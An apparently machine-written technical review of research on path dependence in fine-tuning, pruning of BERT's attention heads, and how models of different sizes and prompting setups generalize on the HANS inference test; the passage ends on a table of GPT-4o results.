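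Hubinger contrasts two views of these biases. With high path dependence, similar training runs can produce very different models, depending on what each happens to learn along the way. With low path dependence, they all reach essentially the same solution, perhaps the simplest one that fits the data. He cites the 100 BERT runs as evidence for high path dependence, along with the large differences between reinforcement learning runs.

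Hubinger cited grokking as evidence for the second view, low path dependence. In grokking, a network trained on arithmetic performs poorly for a long time and then learns the exact algorithm. He also cited Mingard and colleagues, who compared gradient descent with drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that fit the data. The two methods had similar chances of producing a given model, which suggests that the path training takes matters little. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both views plausible.

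The BERT runs support the first view less clearly than he implies in his summary, because their behavior varied on some constructions, such as swaps, but was consistent on others, such as passives.

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, split the question into parts that researchers could test separately: whether runs with different seeds vary, whether they fall into distinct clusters, whether a run stays in its cluster, and whether a check halfway through training predicts the final model. They suspect the answers are correlated but leave this open. High path dependence would make early checks and corrections more useful, because early findings and fixes would last. It would also mean two laboratories using nearly the same procedure might get models with different goals.

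A reader commenting on Hebbar and Hubinger's post cited the BERT runs, which the post itself does not cite, to support the view that path dependence is low for the loss and moderate to high for particular behaviors. This view describes the MNLI and HANS scores well.

Commenters disagreed partly over the definition of path dependence. One described a small network that ended with a different decision boundary if its first 100 or so training steps included a penalty on large weights. The penalty was then removed, but the difference lasted for at least 5,000 steps. Another accepted that a deliberate intervention could have this effect, but would not call the process path-dependent if ordinary random variation rarely did. The BERT runs meet even this stricter definition, since they differed only in their random seed.

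### From connected weights to consistent behavior

Robert Kirk brought the two lines of work together in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* (2023). He proposes treating fine-tuning as roughly path-independent if it always produces linearly connected models. One sign of this would be the success of model souping, which averages the weights of several fine-tuned models to get a better one. The average lies between the models, so a ridge of high loss there would make it perform poorly.

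Kirk draws on Juneja and colleagues' results for RoBERTa, which was pretrained more than BERT, did better on the lexical overlap pairs and showed no clear clusters. He also cites *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), which reports that two copies of T5 fine-tuned on MNLI were connected and that connectivity changed during pretraining. He notes that each of its experiments used only one pair of models. He conjectures that fine-tuning becomes path-independent when pretraining nears convergence, the point where further training brings little improvement. The largest language models of the time were trained on most of their data only once and were far from that point, so he expected their fine-tuning runs to generalize differently from one another.

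The RoBERTa models had no clear clusters, but Juneja and colleagues report barriers among them about as large as those among the BERT models, so RoBERTa is not an example of fine-tuning without barriers.

Kirk's inference from connected weights to similar behavior is also weak. It relies on *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, by Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, which counts two models as using similar mechanisms if the same changes to the input leave their predictions unchanged. The paper shows that models without a linear connection use dissimilar mechanisms, but it does not follow that connected models use similar ones. The large variation in HANS accuracy within the larger BERT cluster is a reason not to assume that they do.

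### Later work on basins

More recent experiments suggest that longer pretraining does not reliably bring runs together. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, changed the weights of one slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Any barrier between the trained copies must come from that change. They applied this method to one of the MultiBERTs, Sellam and colleagues' BERT models, starting from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining.

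Changes made earlier in fine-tuning led to higher barriers. On two of the five tasks, both of them inference tasks (QNLI and RTE), the version with the most pretraining had the highest barriers of the three. Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining could also reduce stability in OLMo, a newer model that they fine-tuned on math problems. They suggest that a model can become brittle by fitting its pretraining data too closely.

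Kwok and colleagues also found that barriers rose with the distance between the weights in small image networks, but that the two had little or no correlation in fine-tuned language models. This makes distance less likely as a general explanation, including for the BERT clusters, although they did not test the MNLI runs.

Some barriers may reveal little about what the models have learned. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes earlier findings that averaging models can disrupt the statistics of a network's internal activity, and that rescaling this activity often removes the apparent barrier. The survey also concludes that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint are usually much better connected than models trained separately. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) considers large pretrained models promising for averaging, partly because they have so many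 weights, but warns that this does not guarantee that any two fine-tuned versions can be averaged safely.

Model size seems to matter for pretraining as well. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of models pretrained with different seeds. The predictions became more alike early on, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest never did. The models also agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, so high average agreement could hide differences on unusual sentences, as MNLI accuracy does for the BERT runs.

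*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that large models sit in wide basins where benchmark scores hardly change, and that these basins become easier to see as models grow. Later training stages create further basins for abilities such as math and coding. Because the study defines basins by benchmark scores, two models in the same basin could still differ on a test like HANS.

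The most direct recent test of connectivity between seeds found more uniform results than the BERT runs. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes training 18 models with different seeds to show particular behaviors, then measuring how often the behavior appeared at five points on the line between two training results. The behavior persisted along that line but disappeared along a line of the same length in a random direction. In a related test on answering in French, German or Spanish, one end of each line came from training on correct answers and the other from imitating a model given an instruction. All 33 combinations of model and language were connected.

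In these experiments, however, the training data specified the behavior being measured. HANS measures behavior that the training data left almost unspecified, and there the seed can still matter in newer models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on language models fine-tuned five times on the same data with different seeds and then scored for harmful answers. In the most extreme case, the scores of a Llama model with about a billion weights ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

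## What the attention heads of one model do

Brown and colleagues' stitching experiments placed the differences between high-scoring and low-scoring BERT runs in the later layers, but each layer has many parts. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) studied these parts in a single BERT fine-tuned on MNLI to find out which ones it needs for ordinary MNLI pairs and which it needs for the HANS pairs where the heuristics fail.

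### Attention heads and pruning

Each of BERT's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, followed by a small feed-forward network called an MLP. An attention head moves information from some tokens to others. For every token i, it computes three vectors of 64 numbers: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The weight that token i gives to token j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √64) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √64),

and the head's result for token i is the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. The layer adds the results of all its heads to the vector that already represents the token, so later layers can use them. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight.

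The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that some of BERT's heads link verbs to their direct objects and others link prepositions to their objects, with over 75% accuracy. Heads like these could help a model detect that a hypothesis has swapped the subject and object.

Pruning removes parts of a trained network. Bhaskar and colleagues gave each head and each MLP a mask value z, with 1 for keeping the part and 0 for removing it. If h(x) is a part's normal output for input x and h̄ is its average output over the training data, the pruned network uses

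z·h(x) + (1 − z)·h̄.

A removed head therefore still contributes its average output, but this carries no information about the particular sentence pair.

To find a mask, they froze BERT's weights, let each z vary between 0 and 1, and used gradient descent to minimise

D + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the full and pruned models, t is the share of parts removed so far, and s is the target share. The search also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to push t towards s. At the end, it rounds each mask value to 0 or 1, and the parts that remain form a subnetwork. The search involves random noise, so different seeds can produce different subnetworks from the same model.

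This method is called structured pruning because it removes whole parts of the model rather than individual weights. Bhaskar and colleagues chose it partly because a mask over individual weights can produce behavior that the original model did not have.

### Twelve prunings of one model

The model they pruned was an atypical BERT run. The table compares its accuracy (%) on four non-entailment subcases with that of the 100 runs by McCoy and colleagues.

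| Non-entailment subcase | Mean of 100 runs | Best of 100 runs | Bhaskar and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 19 | 66 | 86.7 |
| Prepositional phrase (lexical overlap) | 41 | 76 | 73.5 |
| Clause after a word like "if" | 41 | 70 | 33.0 |
| Clause under a verb like "said" | 17 | 42 | 33.4 |

The model did better on swaps than any of the 100 runs, though it was below average on clauses after "if". Longer training may be one reason. Bhaskar and colleagues made about 61,000 updates instead of the usual 37,000 and, like Tu and colleagues, saw HANS accuracy rise long after MNLI accuracy had levelled off. They chose these four subcases because the model generalized best on them.

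They first pruned the model 12 times with different seeds, removing half of its parts each time (50% sparsity). All 12 subnetworks stayed within about 3 points of the full model's 83.3% on MNLI. But their accuracy on clauses after "if" ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, and the best subnetwork did better there than the full model.

The subnetworks also had different strengths. One scored 50.2% on clauses after "if" and 19.5% on swaps, while another scored 18.0% on the clauses and 41.4% on swaps. These differences resemble those between fine-tuning runs, but the subnetworks all had the same weights and differed only in which heads they kept, since the search never removed an MLP.

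At 70% sparsity, the subnetworks still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI, but nearly all of them accepted almost every invalid hypothesis in almost every HANS subcase. They also accepted slightly more of the valid hypotheses than the full model did. HANS accuracy fell fairly smoothly as more parts were removed, and no subnetwork with over 30% removed generalized as well as the full model. Someone who checked only a compressed model's MNLI accuracy could easily miss this loss.

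### Competing subnetworks or a shared core

There are two possible explanations for why one model's subnetworks behave so differently. The model may contain separate solutions to the task, some based on overlap and others on better rules, which compete during training. Or all the subnetworks may share a core of heads that compute simple features, and the model may generalize by adding heads that use this core.

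The first account comes from research on grokking. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network with 1,000 neurons on strings of 40 values, each either 1 or −1. The label was the product of the values at three fixed positions, which the network had to learn. The network first fitted its 1,000 training examples while its accuracy on new ones stayed at chance, then abruptly reached perfect accuracy on those too. At that point, the weights of six or eight neurons had grown rapidly and these neurons determined the predictions, while the weights of the others had shrunk. Eight neurons are enough to compute the label exactly, one for each of the eight possible combinations of the three values.

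If BERT worked this way, subnetworks that generalize should share few parts with subnetworks that rely on overlap. The number of parts BERT needs should also fall when it starts to generalize, as a small subnetwork replaces a larger one. The shared-core account predicts that the subnetworks share parts and that the number of parts in use grows.

Bhaskar and colleagues found nine heads that appeared in all 24 subnetworks, 12 at each level of sparsity. If each of the 12 sparser subnetworks had kept a random 30% of the 144 heads, the expected number common to those 12 would have been

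144 × 0.3¹² ≈ 0.00008.

Random choice is a weak baseline because every search began with the same model and was set up to preserve the same predictions. Still, different searches could have found different solutions if the model had contained separate ones that worked equally well on MNLI. The heads that the sparser subnetworks kept most often also tended to be the ones that the larger subnetworks kept most often (rank correlation 0.82).

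To test the second prediction, Bhaskar and colleagues measured the model's effective size during fine-tuning. This is the size of the smallest subnetwork they could find whose accuracy on a given dataset is within 3 points of the full model's. They pruned saved copies of the model to multiples of 5% sparsity, with three seeds. The effective size stayed roughly constant for MNLI but rose steeply for the HANS subcases as accuracy improved.

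Part of this rise follows from the definition. Before the model generalized, it accepted almost all of the invalid hypotheses, so a small subnetwork that did the same would have been within 3 points of the full model. The later result is more informative, because no small subnetwork took over once the model generalized, whereas one did in the network that Merrill and colleagues studied. The same nine heads appeared in the subnetworks from just before HANS accuracy began to rise, which suggests that the model kept them and added others.

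This result need not apply to all syntactic abilities, or to all stages of training. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how language models learn subject-verb agreement during pretraining. A model with about a billion weights had learned it by step 2,000 of 143,000, but the set of neurons responsible kept shrinking long afterwards. By the end, 18 neurons and one attention head carried most of the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. Bhaskar and colleagues measured growth while BERT was still improving, so the set of heads it needs for HANS might also shrink with much longer fine-tuning.

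### What the shared heads attend to

Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine shared heads the heuristic core. Four of them link repeated words across the premise and hypothesis. For example, when "doctor" and "president" swap places between the two sentences, these heads connect each word with its other occurrence. The remaining heads in the lower layers attend to the previous or next token. Those in the higher layers are harder to interpret but often attend to the marker that separates the sentences, perhaps collecting information from the whole pair.

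Other studies have found similar overlap detectors. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) describes a single neuron in an NLI model that activates when the premise and hypothesis share many words. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) examines a BERT-based search model that reads a query and a document together, much as an NLI model reads a premise and hypothesis. Some of its heads measure how well the document matches each word of the query, and later heads appear to combine these matches into a relevance score, giving rarer words more weight.

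To be useful in this way, a head must find similar words in the other text, not just anywhere in the input. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) proposes that such heads give higher attention scores between a query token and document tokens than between tokens within the document. In BERT, the vector that marks which sentence a token belongs to could help a head make this distinction.

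A head can appear in every subnetwork without being part of a heuristic. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied a Llama model with three billion weights and found that one head shared between tasks mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text. Two others attended to the relevant words whatever the task. Some of the nine BERT heads may likewise do general work that any sentence-pair task requires.

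### Removing the shared heads

If the core heads only caused the model to accept overlapping hypotheses, removing them should improve its HANS scores. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this by ablation, replacing a head's output with its average while leaving the rest of the full model unchanged. The table gives some of their results in percent, with layers and heads numbered from zero.

| Head removed | MNLI | Subject-object swap | Prepositional phrase | Clause after "if" | Clause under a verb |
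|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
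| The heads from layers 2, 3 and 4 together | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

Removing head 0 of layer 4 cut accuracy on swaps from 86.7% to 45.4%, while MNLI accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Without the heads from layers 2, 3 and 4, the model got 3.6% of the swaps right but scored 80.4% on MNLI.

This is probably because a model needs to match words to reject a swap. Suppose the premise is "The doctor advised the president" and the hypothesis is "The president advised the doctor". The model has to connect "doctor" in the hypothesis with "doctor" in the premise, then detect that the doctor gives advice in one sentence and receives it in the other. A head that links the two occurrences makes the first step possible, and its value vector can carry information about the word's role in the premise. Later heads can then compare the roles. If an ablation removes the link, they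 lose the information they need to do this.

Bhaskar and colleagues likewise conclude that heads outside the core depend on its output to compute more complex features. They did not trace the comparison of roles from head to head, so the details of this explanation remain conjecture.

The ablation also shows that the heuristic does not depend on these three heads alone, since the model accepted 96% of the swaps without them. Other heads or the MLPs could have detected the overlap, or the average outputs that replaced the three heads could have favored "entailment". In either case, the three heads mattered more for recognising exceptions to the heuristic than for following it.

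The three heads seem partly able to replace one another on swaps. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 16.4, 18.1 and 41.3 points, or 75.8 in total, but removing all three together lowered it by 83.1. This was not true of clauses after "if", where the separate losses totaled 21.1 points and the joint loss was 12.9.

Two core heads in higher layers behaved more like parts of a harmful shortcut. Removing head 10 of layer 10 raised accuracy on clauses after "if" by 8 points but lowered accuracy on MNLI by nearly 2. These gains are small compared with the losses from removing the lower heads, and Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that deleting the core would not make the model more robust.

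Deleting heads can work better when a shortcut has no legitimate use. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) studies a classifier of movie reviews that had learned to associate certain actors' names with a label, even though the reviewer's opinion does not depend on those names. Some of the classifier's later heads attended strongly to the names, and switching those heads off reduced its reliance on the shortcut. Word overlap does have a legitimate use, because judging entailment depends on finding which words the two sentences share.

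### Removing single weights

Pruning single weights has been more successful at improving HANS scores. In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) searched for weights to delete from a fine-tuned BERT, using a loss that gives less importance to training pairs a deliberately weak model can label. Averaged over five seeds, HANS accuracy rose from 62.0% to 68.7%, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.9%. Pruning with an ordinary loss raised HANS accuracy only to 64.2%, so most of the gain depended on the modified loss.

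The search removed more weights from attention than from the MLPs, and more from early layers than from late ones. Meissner and colleagues suggest that attention heads may therefore be important for encoding the bias. Their suggestion is compatible with the ablation results, because deleting some of a head's weights can change how the model uses overlap without removing all the information the head provides.

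In *A Win-win Deal*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) obtained a much larger improvement. They searched for weights to remove among the 84 million in BERT's layers, using HANS-like examples as well as MNLI. In an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, they found subnetworks with 20% to 70% of these weights removed that scored nearly 100% on HANS and almost matched the full model on MNLI.

This shows that the right mask can turn a biased BERT into an almost unbiased one. It does not establish the account of competing subnetworks, because the mask may have created the solution rather than uncovered one that fine-tuning had built as a separate part of the model. Liu and colleagues also found masks that gave very high HANS accuracy in a pretrained BERT without any fine-tuning of its weights, so choosing which of 84 million weights to keep can teach a network a task, much as ordinary training does. Their result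 still limits what follows from the search by Bhaskar and colleagues, who found no small subnetwork that generalized well when they removed whole heads and tried to preserve the full model's predictions. A different search could find one.

### Evidence from other models

Bhaskar and colleagues repeated their experiments on a fine-tuned RoBERTa, which scored 99.4% on swaps. Its 12 subnetworks at 50% sparsity scored between 46.0% and 87.0% on swaps, and 11 attention heads appeared in all of them. Removing the most important of these heads lowered accuracy on prepositional phrases from 93.2% to 73.9%, but lowered accuracy on swaps only to 89.8%. The model's effective size again grew as it generalized.

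Bhaskar and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases among Quora questions, and found eight heads common to all its subnetworks. Five of these were also in the MNLI core, including head 0 of layer 4. Removing that head lowered accuracy from 14.8% to 3.3% on question pairs with shared words but different meanings. They suggest that pretrained BERT may already have overlap detectors that both kinds of fine-tuning use. This would help explain why BERT becomes biased after only a few dozen NLI examples, but they did not test the heads before fine-tuning.

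GPT-2 fits the account less well. It generalized poorly to HANS, so Bhaskar and colleagues tested it on only one non-entailment subcase, clauses after "if", where the full model scored 47.4%. Its subnetworks averaged 26.9% at 40% sparsity and 33.9% at 60%, so removing more parts improved the score, but accuracy on valid hypotheses fell. Removing some of the shared heads raised accuracy on the invalid clauses by up to 10 points, and removing others lowered it by about 13. They suggest that GPT-2 may also have learned simple heuristics for predicting contradiction.

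All these models are small by current standards, and Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with seven billion or more weights may generalize differently. The researchers also did not identify a full circuit, which would show what each part computes and how the parts pass information to one another.

It is also unclear whether a typical BERT run has the same core, because Bhaskar and colleagues varied the pruning seed but pruned only one BERT fine-tuned on MNLI. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) reports that the subnetworks that best preserve BERT's performance change with the fine-tuning seed, and that their heads do not necessarily encode meaningful linguistic patterns. Pruning the 100 published models the same way could show whether low-scoring runs have the overlap detectors but lack the later heads that use them, or whether their cores also differ.

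Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, looked for heads that connect a word like "who" with the verb it belongs to, as in "The man knows who the teacher liked". They replaced a head's activity on one sentence with its activity on a slightly different sentence and measured how the prediction changed. A few heads in the early to middle layers made this connection across several constructions. Amplifying such heads in Gemma 3, a newer Google model with a billion weights, raised its HANS accuracy only slightly, from 52.3% to 54.9%. This gain may have come from stronger syntactic signals or from a change in the model's general preference for one label.

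## How larger and newer models handle overlap

Most of the experiments so far used the smaller BERT. Later models usually have more weights and more pretraining, and many users now describe a task in a prompt instead of fine-tuning a model for it. HANS has also been public since 2019, so it may be in some of these models' training data. A better score could come from any of these differences.

### Better pretraining at nearly the same size

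The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa comes closest to isolating the effect of pretraining. The smaller RoBERTa has the same basic architecture as BERT and a similar number of weights (125 million against 110 million), but it was pretrained on roughly ten times as much text. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, three BERT runs averaged 29.3% on the HANS non-entailment pairs and three RoBERTa runs averaged 48.2%, a difference of about 19 points, which is more than three times its standard error. Both models averaged 98.5% on the entailment pairs, so RoBERTa did not gain by rejecting more hypotheses of every kind.

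RoBERTa improved much less over BERT on other data. On the SNLI pairs with complete overlap, its non-entailment accuracy was only 4 points higher, though wrong labels in that group may hide part of the improvement. On WANLI, a dataset generated by GPT-3 and checked by crowd workers, RoBERTa scored 59.7% and BERT 56.9%.

### Larger models

In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) fine-tuned ten models of different sizes on MNLI, using two training programs, a standard one from Hugging Face and one they wrote themselves. The table gives average accuracy in percent. HANS accuracy here covers both labels, so a model that always predicts entailment scores 50%.

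| Model | Weights (millions) | MNLI, own program | HANS, standard program | HANS, own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4 | 67.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11 | 76.3 | 51.0 | 52.3 |
| BERT-small | 29 | 78.4 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | 42 | 80.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 84.0 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 86.5 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
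| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 82.1 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 84.2 | 66.6 | 69.2 |
| ALBERT-large | 17 | 85.5 | 70.6 | 70.5 |

Across the four smallest BERT models, from tiny to medium, accuracy rose almost 13 points on MNLI but stayed near 50% on HANS. HANS accuracy began to improve only with BERT-base. BERT-base and BERT-large were pretrained on the same text, so the gap between them is good evidence that size has an effect.

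The number of weights is an imperfect measure of size. ALBERT-base has fewer weights than BERT-small but did far better on HANS. It uses the same weights in every layer, so it performs much more computation than is usual for a model with 11 million weights.

The training program mattered almost as much as the model. BERT-base averaged 54% with one program and 69% with the other on the same dataset. Bhargava and colleagues found that better generalization also required longer fine-tuning, which barely changed the larger models' MNLI accuracy but made a large difference for the smaller BERT models. They also note that published HANS scores for ordinary BERT-base ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%. This range makes it risky to compare a new model's score in one paper with BERT's score in another.

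Several attempts to improve generalization by changing the architecture failed. Adapters are small trainable networks inserted into each layer while the pretrained weights stay fixed. Bhargava and colleagues hoped adapters would preserve the model's general knowledge of language. But on HANS, BERT-large scored 57.2% with adapters and 72.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, while RoBERTa-large scored 75.9% with adapters and 80.0% with ordinary fine-tuning.

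A Siamese network, which encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately, did worse. Its attention heads cannot link words across the two sentences, and only a small classifier compares the results. This design was meant to force the model to learn more abstract patterns, but HANS accuracy stayed between 51% and 53%, and MNLI accuracy fell below ordinary BERT's. With HEX, a debiasing method that removes from BERT's output whatever a simple word-based model also represents, BERT scored 50.6% on HANS and only 56.3% on MNLI.

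Choosing training pairs more carefully gave mixed results. Bhargava and colleagues identified "hard" MNLI pairs, for which a model had low confidence in the correct label throughout training. RoBERTa-large did well on MNLI and HANS after training on a selection of about a quarter of MNLI, but lost its HANS performance when they added another 13%. They found no such selection for BERT-base. Training a RoBERTa model with adapters on 1,024 varied pairs instead of random ones improved its performance on MNLI but not on HANS.

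A last experiment suggests that a preference for entailment can persist in models that do better on HANS. Bhargava and colleagues took the hard pairs, on which the models already had low confidence, and inserted random letters into 30% of the content words. RoBERTa-base became 12 points more accurate on entailment pairs and 8 points less accurate on contradictions, while BERT-base gained 18 points on entailment and lost 29 on contradictions. Both models apparently defaulted to "entailment" when they could not process the sentences properly, even though the inserted letters had reduced the number of exact word matches.

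### Size and length of fine-tuning together

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, tested models after one and six passes through MNLI. They fine-tuned each model six times, with different seeds and learning rates, and reported the median. The table gives accuracy in percent on MNLI and on the lexical overlap part of HANS.

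| Model | Passes | MNLI | Hypothesis follows | Hypothesis does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 |

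Bandel and colleagues measured reliance on overlap by the difference between the last two columns. By this measure, BERT-base improved greatly, from 93.7 to 18.5. But after six passes it accepted 62% of the valid hypotheses and 56.5% of the invalid ones, so it still hardly told them apart and had mostly just become less inclined to answer "entailment". RoBERTa-base learned to reject most of the invalid hypotheses while still accepting nearly all the valid ones.

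Model size had its clearest effect early in training. After one pass through MNLI, RoBERTa-large rejected 81.4% of the invalid hypotheses, compared with 9.7% for RoBERTa-base, although their MNLI scores differed by less than two points. Both had seen MNLI's few exceptions to the heuristic only once, so the larger model may need fewer repetitions to learn from them.

Bandel and colleagues looked for the source of this ability in pretraining. They sorted 3,000 unfamiliar sentences by the probability a group of language models assigned them, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the words better. The large RoBERTa's perplexity was 8% lower than the base version's on probable sentences and 33% lower on improbable ones. For BERT, the figures were 4% and 15%. The larger models were therefore better at predicting rare kinds of text even before fine-tuning. This fits the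 idea that they also learn more from rare training pairs, but the experiment does not directly link the two.

These results are also relevant to the dispute over whether longer training helps. Rajaee and colleagues saw no gain for RoBERTa-base between 3 and 20 passes through the training data, while Bandel and colleagues saw a large gain between 1 and 6. Both could be right if most of the gain happens in the first few passes.

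RoBERTa-large succeeds only on lexical overlap. The RoBERTa-large models that Bhargava and colleagues trained scored 82% on all of HANS. If they accepted every valid hypothesis, they scored about 64% on non-entailment. If they also rejected about 92% of the invalid lexical overlap hypotheses, they averaged only about 50% on the other two groups of invalid hypotheses.

### Fine-tuning and prompting at the same size

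GPT-type models predict the next word of a text, so they can do a task without any change to their weights. For in-context learning, the user writes a prompt with a few solved examples followed by the new pair, and the model continues it with a label. By 2022, several studies had found that in-context learning generalized better than fine-tuning, but their prompted models had hundreds of times as many weights as their fine-tuned ones.

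In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) removed that difference. They used seven versions of Meta's OPT with 125 million to 30 billion weights, all pretrained on the same text. Each model received 16 examples from MNLI or from RTE, a smaller inference dataset, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned the models to answer "Yes" or "No" through the existing word predictor instead of adding a new classifier. They left out MNLI's neutral pairs and tested on the lexical overlap part of HANS, where random guessing would score 50%.

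With MNLI examples in the prompt, most models scored close to chance on HANS. The largest, with 30 billion parameters, averaged 56.7%. Fine-tuning that model gave practically the same average, so prompting had no advantage at equal size. With RTE examples, a fine-tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters did about as well as a prompted one with 30 billion. The earlier advantage of prompting on this kind of test may therefore have come mostly from model size.

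The result for fine-tuning depends on when training stops. Mosbach and colleagues chose the stopping point either by accuracy on ordinary inference data or by accuracy on HANS itself. Choosing by HANS raised the fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model's average by about 10 points. Many of the weaker runs had thus done better on HANS at another point in training, which could not be identified from accuracy on ordinary data.

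HANS accuracy rose with the number of training examples in the larger OPT models. The smallest ones improved on ordinary pairs but stayed poor on HANS, as Utama and colleagues had found for the large RoBERTa (about 350 million weights). Mosbach and colleagues attribute the disagreement with that earlier study to model size. They found similar effects of size in the Pythia models, which were all pretrained on the same data.

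### GPT-3 and GPT-4

In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) tested code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 16 MNLI examples in the prompt. It scored 75.3% on HANS, compared with 71.4% for a fine-tuned BERT-large and 77.1% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. Si and colleagues emphasize that GPT-3's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points from MNLI to HANS, while RoBERTa's fell by 12. But GPT-3's fall was smaller because it started from a lower MNLI score (77.6%, compared with 89.1% for RoBERTa), and RoBERTa still scored higher on HANS.

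The breakdown by heuristic is more informative. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy in percent.

| HANS pairs | Hypothesis follows | Hypothesis does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 87.9 | 96.9 |
| Subsequence | 84.0 | 53.7 |
| Constituent | 87.2 | 42.2 |

GPT-3 rejected almost all the invalid hypotheses in the lexical overlap pairs, presumably including most of the subject-object swaps that BERT got wrong. But it accepted 58% of the invalid hypotheses in the constituent pairs. Some of these errors may come from treating clauses under verbs like "said" as true, as people also tend to do.

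This model was not fine-tuned on MNLI for the test, so MNLI's training pairs cannot be the only source of these errors. Si and colleagues think the errors most likely come from pretraining. The 16 examples in the prompt could also have contributed, because a model can pick up a shortcut from solved examples. *DecodingTrust* (2023) describes prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whose examples made a HANS heuristic look reliable. Examples built on passives or on clauses under verbs could make both models less accurate than they were with no examples, while those built on relative clauses had little effect. GPT-3.5 was easier to mislead than GPT-4.

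### Prompted models in 2025

Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, tested five newer models with eight SNLI examples in the prompt. They compared plain examples with examples that included an explanation of the correct label, and with examples that included an argument for every possible label. In the last case, the model also had to write an argument for each label of the new pair before choosing one. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four sets of examples.

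| Model | SNLI, plain | HANS, plain | HANS, correct label explained | HANS, all labels explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0 | 88.1 | 86.4 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.8 | 86.9 | 87.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.2 | 73.1 | 78.3 | 85.4 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion weights) | 85.5 | 81.0 | 84.1 | 84.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (8 billion) | 59.6 | 74.7 | 78.5 | 81.7 |

GPT-4o scored 88%, between the 76% scored by McCoy and colleagues' crowd workers and the 97% scored by their linguists. The explanations made no clear difference to GPT-4o's score, since its scores with plain examples had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. They raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by 12 points without changing any weights, so a low score with one prompt does not necessarily mean that a model lacks the ability. These averages do not show whether the remaining errors are mainly on the non-entailment pairs.

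*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), another test of GPT-4o, offers some evidence on that point. The model had to answer "Yes" or "No" without being given examples, and some prompts included an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) of each sentence. An AMR is a graph that records the events in a sentence and who takes part in them, so it makes a swapped subject and object explicit.

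| GPT-4o's input | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 91 | 82 |
| Sentences and graphs | 75 | 87 |
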